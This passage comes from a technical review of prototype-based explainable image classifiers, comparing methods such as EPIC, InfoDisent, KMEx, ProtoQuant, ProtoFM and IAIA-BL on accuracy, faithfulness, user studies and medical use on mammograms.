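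| ResNet-34 | 62.3 / 53.3 (TesNet) | 79.5 / 66.3 (Eval) | 82.3% / 82.8% (TesNet) |
| ResNet-152 | 60.0 / 50.7 (Eval) | 76.0 / 65.7 (Eval) | 86.2% / 83.8% (Eval) |
| VGG-19 | 49.7 / 46.8 (TesNet) | 56.9 / 62.7 (ProtoPool) | 81.2% / 81.4% (TesNet) |
| DenseNet-121 | 65.2 / 63.1 (TesNet) | 82.8 / 66.1 (TesNet) | 84.1% / 84.8% (TesNet) |
| DenseNet-161 | 60.0 / 62.2 (TesNet) | 80.7 / 67.5 (TesNet) | 85.9% / 84.7% (Eval) |

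The split head scores best in ten of the 15 comparisons. TesNet is more accurate with three backbones, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, and more consistent with DenseNet-161. ProtoPool is 5.8 points more stable with VGG-19. Some of the leads stated in the paper's text are larger than those in its results table. For example, the text gives a 23.7-point lead in stability with DenseNet-121, but that is the lead over EvalProtoPNet, and the lead over TesNet is 16.7 points.

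These results are good for a network that wasn't trained to have prototypes, and they weaken the case that consistent part-prototypes require a special architecture. The accuracy figures are less informative because they are those of the ordinary networks that Tan and colleagues trained. Their ResNet-152 reached 86.2%, while Chen and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-152 reached 81.5%, so a good part of the lead over older prototype networks may come from better training.

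ImageNet is where the post-hoc approach has the clearest practical advantage. Tan and colleagues took the released code of four part-prototype networks, changed the numbers of classes and prototypes, and ran it with a pretrained ResNet-34:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, also after splitting the head | 75.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 63.4% |
| TesNet | Out of memory |
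| ProtoPool | Out of memory |

The last two ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card even with one image at a time, though a larger card might run them. The losses of 9.6 and 11.7 points may also be partly avoidable, because the developers of these networks had not designed their settings for ImageNet. On CUB, tuning and cosine similarity raised ProtoPNet's accuracy by up to 5.3 points. Still, splitting the head needs no tuning of the classifier, and its accuracy is known in advance.

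That guarantee applies only if the network averages its cells and then uses a linear head. The usual ViT-Base predicts from a classification token instead, and reaches 80.7% accuracy. To apply the method, Tan and colleagues used a version that averages the cells, which reaches 76.3%. A developer whose deployed model uses the token would therefore get an explanation of a different and less accurate classifier. The transformer's prototypes also overlapped more than ResNet-34's. The method set negative values in the transformer's embeddings to zero before factorising, so the initial prototypes leave out part of what the network computes.

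Carretero and colleagues object that post-hoc methods explain a representation they can't reshape, so the features the network has already learned limit the quality of the prototypes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this. It is a drawback for someone who wants the clearest possible classifier, but less of one for someone investigating a model already in use, because if the network mixes up two parts, the explanation should show that.

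The split also makes it possible to remove a single prototype's contribution to a prediction. Tan and colleagues tried this on a photograph of an oboe that the network had misclassified. One of the prototypes responded to long thin pipes, and when they set its contribution to zero, the prediction changed to "oboe". This is a single case, and they knew the right answer. Deleting a prototype also deletes its share of the residual, so the correction doesn't prove that the pipe shape caused the mistake.

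### Attribution axioms and max pooling

Tan and colleagues also claim that their heat maps are more faithful than ProtoPNet's. They appeal to four axioms for attribution, the division of a prediction among the features of an input. Completeness requires the shares to add up to the prediction. Sensitivity requires a feature's share to be zero exactly when the prediction doesn't depend on that feature. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs. Symmetry requires features that play the same role to have equal shares.

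Here the features are the cells of the embedding. Suppose a prototype scores 4, 2, 1 and 1 in a grid of four cells. ProtoPNet's activation map colours all four, but max pooling passes only the 4 to the head. The map adds up to 8 while the pooled score is 4, which violates completeness. If the second cell's score rises from 2 to 3, its colour changes but the logit stays the same, which violates sensitivity. According to Tan and colleagues, max pooling also violates linearity, so only symmetry holds. With average pooling, the score is 2 and each cell contributes a quarter of its value, so all four axioms hold.

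ProtoPNet could avoid most of this criticism by colouring only the highest-scoring cell in its map and giving it the whole 4. The shares would then add up to the score, and cells that made no difference would stay blank. Two cells that tied for the highest score could get 2 each. The map wouldn't show that the second-highest cell would determine the score if the highest one disappeared, but it would correctly show how the network scored this photograph.

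Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, also distinguish ProtoPNet's decision from its heat maps. They point out that its head is a linear function of the prototype distances and therefore satisfies the axioms with respect to those distances, but the heat maps violate completeness. They also use a small two-layer network to show that an enlarged grid does not, in general, reliably show which pixels mattered. This second objection also applies to Tan and colleagues' heat maps, which enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

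Any split of *v* satisfies the axioms, including the one that gave scores of 40 and −38. The axioms guarantee that the contributions add up properly, but not that a prototype labelled "head" represents a head.

### InfoDisent's new head

Another way to find part-prototypes is to treat each channel of the embedding as one. A channel is a fixed position in every cell's vector, such as the 37th of 512 numbers. In an ordinary network, a channel often responds to several unrelated things, and a visual feature is spread over many channels. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, try to separate the features with an orthogonal matrix *U*, which can rotate the vectors but doesn't change their lengths or the distances between them.

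InfoDisent freezes the backbone and multiplies every cell's vector by *U*. For each channel, it keeps only the highest positive and the lowest negative value in the grid and adds the two. If a channel has the values 3, 1, 0 and −2, the result is 3 − 2 = 1. A new head multiplies these sums by non-negative weights. Because the head receives values from at most two cells per channel, training favours channels that carry a lot of information in one place. The explanation shows the five most important channels, each with the five training images that activate it most.

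Struski and colleagues call this a hybrid between post-hoc and built-in explanation. The backbone is unchanged, but the pooling and the head are new, so the result is a new classifier whose predictions can differ from the original network's. On full CUB photographs it was more accurate than the original, by 2.3 points with ResNet-34, 0.8 with ResNet-50 and 2.4 with DenseNet-121. On ImageNet it was less accurate, sometimes by a lot.

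### EPIC's reversible transform

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, keep InfoDisent's idea of transforming the channels but also keep the original average pooling and head, so they can undo the transform. If *A* is the matrix of head weights, EPIC multiplies every cell by an invertible matrix *U* and replaces *A* with *A U*⁻¹. Averaging and matrix multiplication can swap places, so

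*A U*⁻¹ · average(*U x*) = *A* · average(*x*).

A cell with the vector (3, 3) has a score of 9 for a class with weights (2, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees turns the cell's vector into (4.24, 0) and the weights into (2.12, −0.71). The score is still 9, but it now comes from a single channel.

EPIC chooses *U* to make the channels as pure as possible. To measure a channel's purity in an image, it finds the cell where the channel is strongest and computes

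purity = channel's value in that cell / length of the cell's vector.

In the example, purity rises from 0.71 to 1. Nauta and colleagues' purity for PIP-Net is a different measure, based on body parts. Training changes only *U*. It starts with the 100 training images that most activate each channel and gradually reduces that number to five. It reselects the images every two epochs because the channels change. With the larger models, training on ImageNet takes up to 16 hours on one graphics card.

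As with Tan and colleagues' split, any invertible matrix would give the same logits, so the exact sum is not evidence for this particular *U*. Purity is a reason to prefer one matrix over another, but it measures whether a feature occupies a single channel, not whether a person can recognise the feature.

EPIC has no residual to distribute, because its 512 channels together always reproduce the logit, but a user sees only a few of those channels. Struski and colleagues measured how many channels supply 95% of the contributions in InfoDisent and found that it needs far fewer than an ordinary ResNet-34. The same count for EPIC would show how much its short list leaves out. EPIC's ranking can also miss supporting evidence, because it replaces negative channel averages with zero before multiplying them by the channels' weights. A channel with an average of −1 and a weight of −2 adds 2 to the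 logit but gets a rank score of zero.

The ImageNet accuracies show the practical difference between undoing the transform and training a new head:

| Backbone | Original network | EPIC | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| Swin-S | 83.7% | 83.7% | 81.4% |

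Struski and colleagues write that InfoDisent matches classical models on ImageNet. That is nearly true for some recent backbones, such as MaxViT, where accuracy falls from 83.4% to 83.3%. It isn't true for ResNet-50, which loses 13 points. With ResNet-34, InfoDisent loses 9.2 points, about as much as ProtoPNet in Tan and colleagues' test, even though its backbone stays frozen. (The original ResNet-34 scores 75.1% there and 73.3% here, presumably because the two groups used different pretrained weights.)

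Borycki and colleagues also tested EPIC on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Researchers can remove a bird's beak or wing and check whether the explanation gave that part the right importance. On ResNet-50, EPIC equalled the best overall score among the methods compared. This is better evidence of faithfulness than unchanged logits, because a poorly chosen *U* could fail the test.

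### User tests and access to data

Both groups ran the same two user studies, with 60 participants per dataset and 20 questions each. In one study, participants saw an image and the model's explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and tried to pick the class the model had predicted. The results for ProtoPNet and for Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, come from earlier studies with other participants.

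| Method and dataset | Accepted correct predictions | Rejected wrong predictions | Picked the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, CUB | 61.1% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| InfoDisent, CUB | 80.7% | 42.7% | 64.7% |
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 73.2% | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM, CUB | 72.4% | 32.8% | – |
| EPIC, ImageNet | 63.7% | 44.7% | 56.8% |
| InfoDisent, ImageNet | 60.2% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 44.8% | – |

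On CUB, EPIC's explanations led participants to accept most of the wrong predictions. If correct and wrong predictions were equally common, participants would judge about 45% of them correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The figure is 53% for Grad-CAM, 60% for ProtoPNet and 62% for InfoDisent. When asked to pick the predicted class, participants using EPIC's explanations were right 55% of the time. Borycki and colleagues report that this is significantly above chance, but it is only five points above.

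Exact logits therefore don't make an explanation useful to people. One reason may be that an explanation of a wrong prediction shows evidence the network did find in the image. If a sparrow has a streaked breast like that of the wrongly predicted species, the matching pictures will look convincing. EPIC also did worse than InfoDisent on all but one of these measures, so a head with few cells to combine and no negative weights may be easier for users to follow.

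EPIC works only with networks that have a pooling layer followed by a single linear layer. It also needs images to search for prototypes, which is a problem when the training data are confidential. *ProDG*, a follow-up that shares several authors with EPIC, removes this requirement by generating the images. For each channel, it learns a prompt that makes the image generator FLUX produce images in which that channel is as pure as possible. As in EPIC, the head compensates for the transform, so predictions don't change.

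Generated pictures can't help a developer trace a fault to particular training photographs, because they don't use any. They are also limited to what the generator can draw. *ProDG* acknowledges that specialised subjects would require a specialised generator. Those subjects probably include much of medical imaging, where confidentiality matters most.

In *ProDG*'s user study, participants chose the explanation that better matched the image 73% of the time on ImageNet, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, but the tasks were different. *ProDG*'s participants compared prototypes whose prompts started from strongly activated class names with prototypes whose prompts started from random ones. EPIC's participants had to distinguish the model's two highest-scoring classes, which are likely to look much more alike. The generated pictures had a much smaller advantage when participants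 ranked all three methods directly. ProDG's average rank was 1.85, compared with 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC.

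## KMEx and ProtoQuant: putting prototypes on an already trained backbone

A developer with a trained network can keep its backbone and replace only the head. This avoids most of the training that ProtoPNet needs, but unlike an exact decomposition of the old head, it can change the predictions. KMEx, from Gautam and colleagues, replaces the head with whole-image prototypes and needs almost no training. ProtoQuant uses part-prototypes and trains a new head on them.

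### Clustering each class

KMEx (K-Means Explainer) runs the training images through the frozen backbone and applies k-means to the embeddings of each class separately. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. The final centres are the prototypes, and KMEx gives a new image the class of the closest one.

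Clustering each class separately is an old way to find prototypes; *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2012) did this with k-medoids. A k-means centre may match no training example, so KMEx shows the user the closest training image. That image only approximates the vector used in the computation, whereas ProtoPNet's projection makes the two identical.

Suppose an embedding is a single number and the old head assigns negative numbers to sparrows and positive ones to woodpeckers. The average sparrow is at −1 and the average woodpecker at 3. The old head classifies an input at 0.5 as a woodpecker, but KMEx classifies it as a sparrow because it is 1.5 from the sparrow prototype and 2.5 from the woodpecker prototype. Every input between 0 and 1 changes class this way. If k-means had found two woodpecker clusters, centered at 1 and 4, the boundary would be back at 0.

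KMEx explains only its own predictions, which is why Gautam and colleagues call it "another model". If the original network predicts a woodpecker with a score of 0.5 and KMEx shows a sparrow, KMEx can't explain the network's prediction.

The new decision rule is closer to the old one than it looks. If *h* is the embedding and *p* a prototype, then

‖*h* − *p*‖² = ‖*h*‖² − 2 *h* · *p* + ‖*p*‖².

The first term is the same for every prototype, so the closest prototype is the one with the highest value of 2 *h* · *p* − ‖*p*‖². With one prototype per class, this is an ordinary linear head whose weights come from the class averages instead of from training. With several prototypes per class, each class's score is the highest of its prototypes' linear scores.

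### Accuracy and running time

Gautam and colleagues tested KMEx on seven datasets with a ResNet-34 backbone, using 20 prototypes per class for CelebA and five per class for the others. The last column gives the share of ProtoPNet's prototypes that are ghosts, meaning they are not the closest prototype for any training example.

| Dataset | ResNet-34 | KMEx | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet's ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
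| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 61.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.4% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 58.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 16.5% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 22.1% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 15.6% |
| CelebA (male or female portraits) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 69.5% |

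KMEx's accuracy stays within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's on every dataset, while ProtoPNet's ranges from 3.7 points below it to 1.8 above. But two classifiers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10, with error rates of 14.4% and 14.7%, KMEx and the ordinary network could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 29.1% of the images. Someone who wants to use KMEx to learn about the original network should measure this disagreement directly.

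Gautam and colleagues also compared heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a prediction back to the pixels. The average divergence from the original network's maps, where 0 means identical, was between 0.09 and 0.72 for KMEx and between 0.75 and 4.79 for ProtoPNet. KMEx's lower divergence is expected because it keeps the original backbone, where most of the tracing takes place.

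Accuracy hardly changed with the number of prototypes per class, even when there was only one. A well-trained backbone already gathers each class around its average, so the extra prototypes mainly show the user different kinds of example. KMEx's high accuracy therefore isn't evidence that its five prototypes correspond to real subgroups. Accuracy did depend on the clustering algorithm, falling to 75.1% on MNIST and 26.4% on QuickDraw with bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits the data in two. These drops are surprisingly large given how well a single average per class works.

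In a preliminary test on bird photographs, the ordinary ResNet-34 reached 78.6% accuracy, and KMEx with ten prototypes per species reached 78.4%. Gautam and colleagues describe a dataset of 6,000 photographs, which is the older version of CUB, so these figures aren't comparable with those for the 2011 version. They also tried clustering the 49 cells of each photograph and letting every cell vote for a species. Accuracy fell to 70.0%, and some of the prototypes showed background. Much of the loss may be because cells of sky or branches also get a vote.

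KMEx is faster than ProtoPNet, which took between 4 and 16 times as long across the seven datasets. On one graphics card, KMEx took 346 seconds on MNIST and 3,975 on CelebA, while ProtoPNet took 3,597 and 20,885. KMEx's times include training the ResNet-34, so converting an already trained network takes even less time.

### Ghost prototypes

Gautam and colleagues measure how common ghost prototypes are with

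ghosting = 1 − (prototypes that are closest to at least one training example) / (all prototypes).

ProtoPNet's ghosting rate runs from 0.16 on QuickDraw to 0.70 on CelebA, where about 28 of its 40 prototypes are ghosts. KMEx has no ghosts on any of the datasets. This follows almost directly from k-means, which assigns each embedding to the closest centre of its class. A centre could become a ghost only if every embedding assigned to it were closer to a prototype of another class. Some ghosting appeared when Gautam and colleagues increased the number of prototypes on STL-10.

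They describe ghosts as prototypes that the model never uses for prediction. That is true of a nearest-prototype classifier on its training data, but not of ProtoPNet, whose head adds up the scores of all the prototypes. Suppose an image has squared distances of 0.30 and 0.31 to two prototypes. ProtoPNet scores them 1.47 and 1.44, so the second adds almost as much to the logit as the first. Yet the second counts as a ghost if the first is always slightly closer. A high ghosting rate in ProtoPNet is therefore better evidence of redundant or badly placed prototypes than of unused ones.

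The ProtoPNet in these experiments also differs from the usual one, because Gautam and colleagues averaged its grid of cells to get whole-image prototypes and make all the models comparable. The same count would be misleading for part-prototypes. A head prototype might be the best match in every photograph of a species, and a good wing prototype would then count as a ghost. The rates in the table therefore can't be applied to the part-based ProtoPNet.

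### Measuring diversity by entropy

To measure how much prototypes differ from one another, Gautam and colleagues compare each one with all the prototypes, including itself, and turn the similarities into shares with a softmax. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by the logarithm of the number of prototypes and averaged over all prototypes. A prototype that is similar only to itself scores near 0, and one that is equally similar to all scores 1, so a low score means high diversity. KMEx scored 0.000 on six datasets and 0.026 on CelebA, while ProtoPNet scored between 0.12 and 0.72.

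The score depends heavily on the scale of the embedding. KMEx uses the negative distance as its similarity. For two prototypes at a distance of 1, the similarities are 0 and −1, the shares are 73% and 27%, and the score is 0.84. Multiplying every distance by ten changes the shares to 99.995% and 0.005% and lowers the score to 0.0007. Yet the prototypes' relative positions are unchanged, and if the images' embeddings are scaled by the same factor, every prediction stays the same. KMEx's zeros may therefore reflect the size of the distances in ResNet-34's embedding more than variety among the prototypes.

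Gautam and colleagues also deliberately use each model's own similarity function, so that the score measures diversity by that model's own definition. This makes scores hard to compare between models. For two prototypes at a distance of 0.5, ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula with ε = 0.0001 gives a score of 0.006, while KMEx's negative distance gives 0.96.

This probably explains an odd result. When Gautam and colleagues applied k-means to the embedding that ProtoPNet had learned, measured diversity got worse on six of the seven datasets, though the change on CelebA was negligible. On MNIST the score rose from 0.17 to 0.34. It improved only on STL-10, from 0.12 to 0.03. But when they looked at the MNIST prototypes, the k-means ones were much more varied, especially for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7. The conversion had changed the similarity function as well as the prototypes, so the higher score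 doesn't show that the new prototypes are more alike. A fairer test would score both sets with the same function, after scaling the distances to a common average.

### Which attributes the prototypes cover

Each portrait in CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, which allows a test that doesn't depend on distances. Gautam and colleagues trained the models to distinguish men from women, represented each prototype by its nearest training portrait, and counted how many of the attributes these portraits captured. ProtoPNet never captured more than 32, even with more than 12 prototypes. With k-means, the number kept rising as they added prototypes, for every embedding they tried, including ProtoPNet's own. The attributes also occurred together in more realistic combinations with k-means.

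Compared with the entropy score, this is better evidence that k-means spreads its prototypes more widely than ProtoPNet does. It isn't clear how much of the coverage is due to the clustering, because random portraits would also cover many attributes. If 5% of people have an attribute, 40 random portraits have an 87% chance of including it at least once. A portrait with a hat also doesn't mean that the network represents hats, because the person in the training image closest to the prototype may just happen to be wearing one.

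### How ProtoQuant learns its part-prototypes

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) clusters patches and shares the resulting prototypes between classes. It starts from a trained classifier and keeps the backbone frozen throughout. The first stage learns a codebook, a list of prototype vectors, without labels. It assigns each grid cell to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity, then minimises the average squared distance between the cells and their prototypes. Only the prototypes move, each towards the average of its cells, much as in k-means. Quantising a photograph means replacing each cell's vector with its prototype.

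In the second stage, ProtoQuant discards the old head, also freezes the codebook, and trains a new head like PIP-Net's, applying the softmax in each cell to the cosine similarities. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) note in *DisParQ* that the final classifier therefore uses graded similarities, although the codebook comes from quantisation.

The formula for this softmax is inconsistent with the text's description of its sharpness. The formula multiplies the similarities by a constant α, which Janusz and colleagues set to 0.1, and they write that smaller values make the softmax sharper. Multiplying by a smaller number makes it flatter. With α at 0.1, a prototype with a cosine similarity of 0.9 would get only 1.04 times the share of one with 0.5. The software presumably divides by 0.1 instead, which would make the ratio about 55.

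Janusz and colleagues claim that quantisation grounds the prototypes in the training data. But the prototypes, like KMEx's centres, are close to averages and need not equal the embedding of any real patch. Users see the training patches nearest to each prototype.

### ProtoQuant's accuracy and the length of its explanations

InfoDisent also puts a new head on a frozen backbone. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ProtoQuant loses far less accuracy than InfoDisent, but the two are close with the other backbones.

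| Backbone | Original network | ProtoQuant | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% | 67.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% | 79.2% |

The ViT-B/16 is a version fine-tuned to average its patches, because the method discards the classification token. The usual version reaches 81.1%.

On birds, cars, dogs and flowers, ProtoQuant's accuracy ranges from 2.0 points below the ordinary network to 2.6 above, depending on the backbone and dataset. With ConvNeXt-Tiny it reaches 87.6% on CUB, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary network and 84.3% for PIP-Net. However, it starts from a classifier that already has a head for CUB's 200 bird species, so someone must first have trained at least that head, and presumably the frozen backbone too, on bird photographs.

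Before replacing the old head, Janusz and colleagues tested it on quantised photographs, with each cell replaced by a prototype. It classified 84.6% correctly with 500 prototypes for all 200 species, and 87.7% with 32,000. A few hundred typical patches evidently preserve most of the information the old head uses. The new head did slightly better with 500 prototypes, at 86.0%, and gained little from larger codebooks.

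The explanations are a bigger problem than the accuracy. Janusz and colleagues limited each species to its most heavily weighted prototypes and measured accuracy again:

| Prototypes per species | Frozen prototypes | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.8% | – |
| 50 | 85.1% | – |
| 20 | 77.5% | – |
| 10 | 67.2% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 78.2% |
| 1 | 31.3% | 42.0% |

The most accurate version draws on far more prototypes than a person could read. Ten per species are enough only after further training adapts the prototypes to the classification task, which moves them away from the positions set by quantisation. A developer can therefore hardly use this method to get both a codebook that describes the frozen embedding and a short explanation of an accurate classifier.

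Freezing the backbone reduced the average time per epoch from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds on CUB. But ProtoQuant trains for 30 epochs in each of its two stages, so the total time saved depends on how many epochs the full model would need.

### The quality of ProtoQuant's prototypes

The attack by Sacha and colleagues changes only pixels outside a prototype's box. Under this attack, ProtoQuant lost 1.7 points of accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.35 with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, while ProtoPNet lost 8.2 with a ResNet-34. With DeiT-Small, the attacked prototype's score fell by only 0.07%, but its box moved by 20.3%, nearly as much as ProtoPNet's 24.0%. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to the way current methods draw the boxes. The small change in score is hard to interpret because the sharpness of the softmax is uncertain, and a nearly flat softmax would keep the scores steady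 whatever happened to the features. The small loss of accuracy is more convincing evidence of robustness, although some of it may be due to the more modern backbones.

ProtoQuant's prototypes are not especially consistent. By PIP-Net's measure, their purity on CUB averages 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46 and half of PIP-Net's 0.93. PIP-Net uses a much finer grid and trains its backbone. A version of PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid scored 0.34. The results table lists that version as frozen, but the text describes its final stage as trainable. On FunnyBirds, the dataset of computer-generated birds with removable parts, ProtoQuant scored 0.73, InfoDisent 0.68 and ProtoPNet 0.48.

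### Prototype classifiers on frozen foundation models

ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt learned from labelled photographs. Several recent methods instead start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks. Most of these methods use DINOv2, as Zhu and colleagues did.

*ComFe* (Mannix, Hodgkinson and Bondell, 2024) keeps the backbone frozen but trains a small transformer that summarises each photograph as five vectors. It compares these vectors, rather than patches in the backbone's own embedding, with three prototypes per class and an equal number for the background, and illustrates each prototype with its nearest training examples. The settings are the same for all datasets, apart from a larger batch and fewer epochs on ImageNet, so a developer has little to tune. But the transformer computes each vector from the whole photograph, so a vector that seems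 to represent the head may also contain information from elsewhere.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, place a trained projector between DINOv2 and the prototypes of their model, ProtoFM. The projector, the prototypes and a head without negative weights have 1.3 million trainable parameters in total. The model uses only 74 prototypes for all 200 bird species, and about six per prediction. They do not project the prototypes onto training patches because, they argue, neither of two leading theories of how people represent concepts ties a concept to one example.

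Pruning matters because a score sheet can leave out most of the evidence. Turbé and colleagues found that the prototypes shown on a typical sheet often supply less than half of the predicted class's score, and they propose printing that percentage on the sheet. This would be an easy improvement for any model that adds up prototype scores.

ProtoFM scored 0.92 on FunnyBirds, higher than every other prototype model tested and all 24 combinations of model and explanation method in the original benchmark. Its consistency was 0.65, lower than PIP-Net's, but a prototype can match the same part every time without that part being the reason for the prediction. PIP-Net scored zero on a test of whether an explanation identifies the parts that distinguish one class from another.

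The usual accuracy baseline here is a linear probe, an ordinary linear head trained on the frozen embedding. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) is a useful comparison that doesn't use prototypes. It transforms each patch with a small trained network, averages the results, and assigns every class five of 50 shared features with equal weights.

| Model | CUB | CUB, linear probe | Stanford Cars | Cars, linear probe |
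|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoFM | 86.3% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3% | 87.9% | 94.0% | 91.7% |

ProtoFM and DINO-QPM are compared with different probes, although both use the same size of DINOv2. ProtoFM's 4.2-point lead on cars would shrink to 0.7 points against the stronger probe. DINO-QPM is more accurate than ProtoFM on both datasets, so a compact, accurate classifier on a frozen backbone doesn't need prototypes. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that prototypes are deceptive because the model's measure of similarity need not match a person's. Their own features don't rely on the claim that two patches look alike, but users still have to infer each feature's meaning from heat maps.

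In *DisParQ*, Pardyl and colleagues learn the prototypes without class labels. The model keeps at most 16 of 1,024 prototypes for each photograph, assigns every location to exactly one of them, and adds a code for how the part looks, such as the type of wheel. A small transformer then reconstructs DINOv2's summary embedding of the photograph from this description. A linear probe reached 83.2% on ImageNet with the reconstruction and 83.4% with the original embedding, so the description loses very little. But the transformer combines the parts in ways that are hard to follow, and the prediction is no longer a simple sum of their scores.

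*Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) adds no extra layers to its backbone, DINOv3, because a trained adapter could overfit a small collection of wildlife photographs. Each prototype is a set of vectors in the embedding of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, so one prototype can cover a curved horn. The drawback is that the embedding can't adjust to the task. When Zhu and colleagues trained extra layers on top of DINOv2, accuracy improved greatly, but the prototypes stayed distinct only with an additional loss.

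*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) points out that end-to-end training makes it impossible to separate prototype quality from backbone adaptation. Claims that frozen models beat older ones have the reverse problem, because the gap can also reflect a difference in backbones. Turbé and colleagues compare ProtoFM's 86.3% on CUB with ProtoPNet's 79.2%, but that ProtoPNet used an older, weaker backbone. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a ProtoPNet with a DINOv2 backbone reached 88.2%.

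The choice of backbone can matter more than the choice of prototype method. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, lowered ProtoFM's accuracy on CUB to 77.4% but raised it on cars to 93.6%. DINO-QPM fell from 88.3% to 37.1% on CUB with the original DINO. For specialised images, a suitable foundation model may not exist. Where one does, the method can transfer: with a backbone trained on chest X-rays, ProtoFM detected pneumonia with an area under the ROC curve of 86.1, compared with 88.4 for a linear probe. (This area is the percentage of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model gives the sick patient the higher score.)

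## Finding and correcting faults through prototypes: mammograms and confounded data

A classifier can be accurate because it relies on a confounder, a feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The compression artefacts in the bird photographs were an artificial example. In medical images, the confounder may be the type of scanner or text printed on an X-ray. Prototypes can help an expert notice such a feature. If the network also computes its predictions from the prototypes, the expert can try to remove it.

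### IAIA-BL: classifying the margins of breast lesions

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet to mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. The model receives the area around a lesion that a radiologist has already found and classifies the lesion's margin. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has thin spikes radiating from it, which suggest cancer.

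An ordinary ProtoPNet, the first model tried, had high validation accuracy, but some of its prototypes for spiculated margins showed healthy tissue. ProtoPNet's training doesn't require prototypes to come from the lesion.

To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. For each marked image, training adds

penalty = Σ ‖activation outside the marked area‖ + Σ ‖activation anywhere‖,

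where the first sum covers the prototypes of the image's own margin type and the second covers all the others. If a spiculated prototype matches healthy tissue next to a spiculated lesion, the penalty rises. A match on the marked spicules costs nothing. The number 30 understates the experts' work, because radiologists also drew a rectangle around every lesion, and for images without detailed marks the penalty applies outside the rectangle.

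Barnett and colleagues also changed the pooling. A margin extends over many cells of the 14 by 14 grid, so IAIA-BL averages the nine highest scores instead of taking only the highest.

The dataset contains 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. The study excluded lesions with obscured or microlobulated margins, which were more than half of the total. This left 516 images, 78 of them for testing. The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and an ordinary VGG-16. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

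| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type, AUROC | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Malignancy, AUROC | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |
| Highlighted pixels on the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Highlighted pixels on the marked margin | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

There is no sign that IAIA-BL classifies margins less accurately than VGG-16, its black-box counterpart, even though Barnett and colleagues chose the VGG-16 version with the best test accuracy, which favours VGG-16. But the test set is so small that the 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL runs from 0.905 to 0.996, so a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected.

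The improvement over ProtoPNet may come mostly from the new pooling, since some models trained without the penalty were among those with the highest AUROC in the validation experiments. The marked images seem to do more to improve where the prototypes match than to improve classification.

The model's labels also agreed with the radiologist's more closely than radiologists agreed with one another in earlier studies (Cohen's kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.65). This comparison favors the model because it was trained on the same radiologist's labels and had only three margin types to choose from.

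IAIA-BL predicts malignancy from the three margin scores alone:

malignancy score = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated.

The model subtracts 155 from this score, divides by 100 and converts the result to a probability. Raising the spiculated score by 10 therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.8. A doctor who thinks the model has overrated the spicules can work out how much a lower score would change the prediction. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer themselves, with more information than the model had, reached an AUROC of 0.91.

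### Measuring attention to the margin

The last two rows of the table report activation precision:

activation precision = highlighted pixels inside the relevant area / all highlighted pixels.

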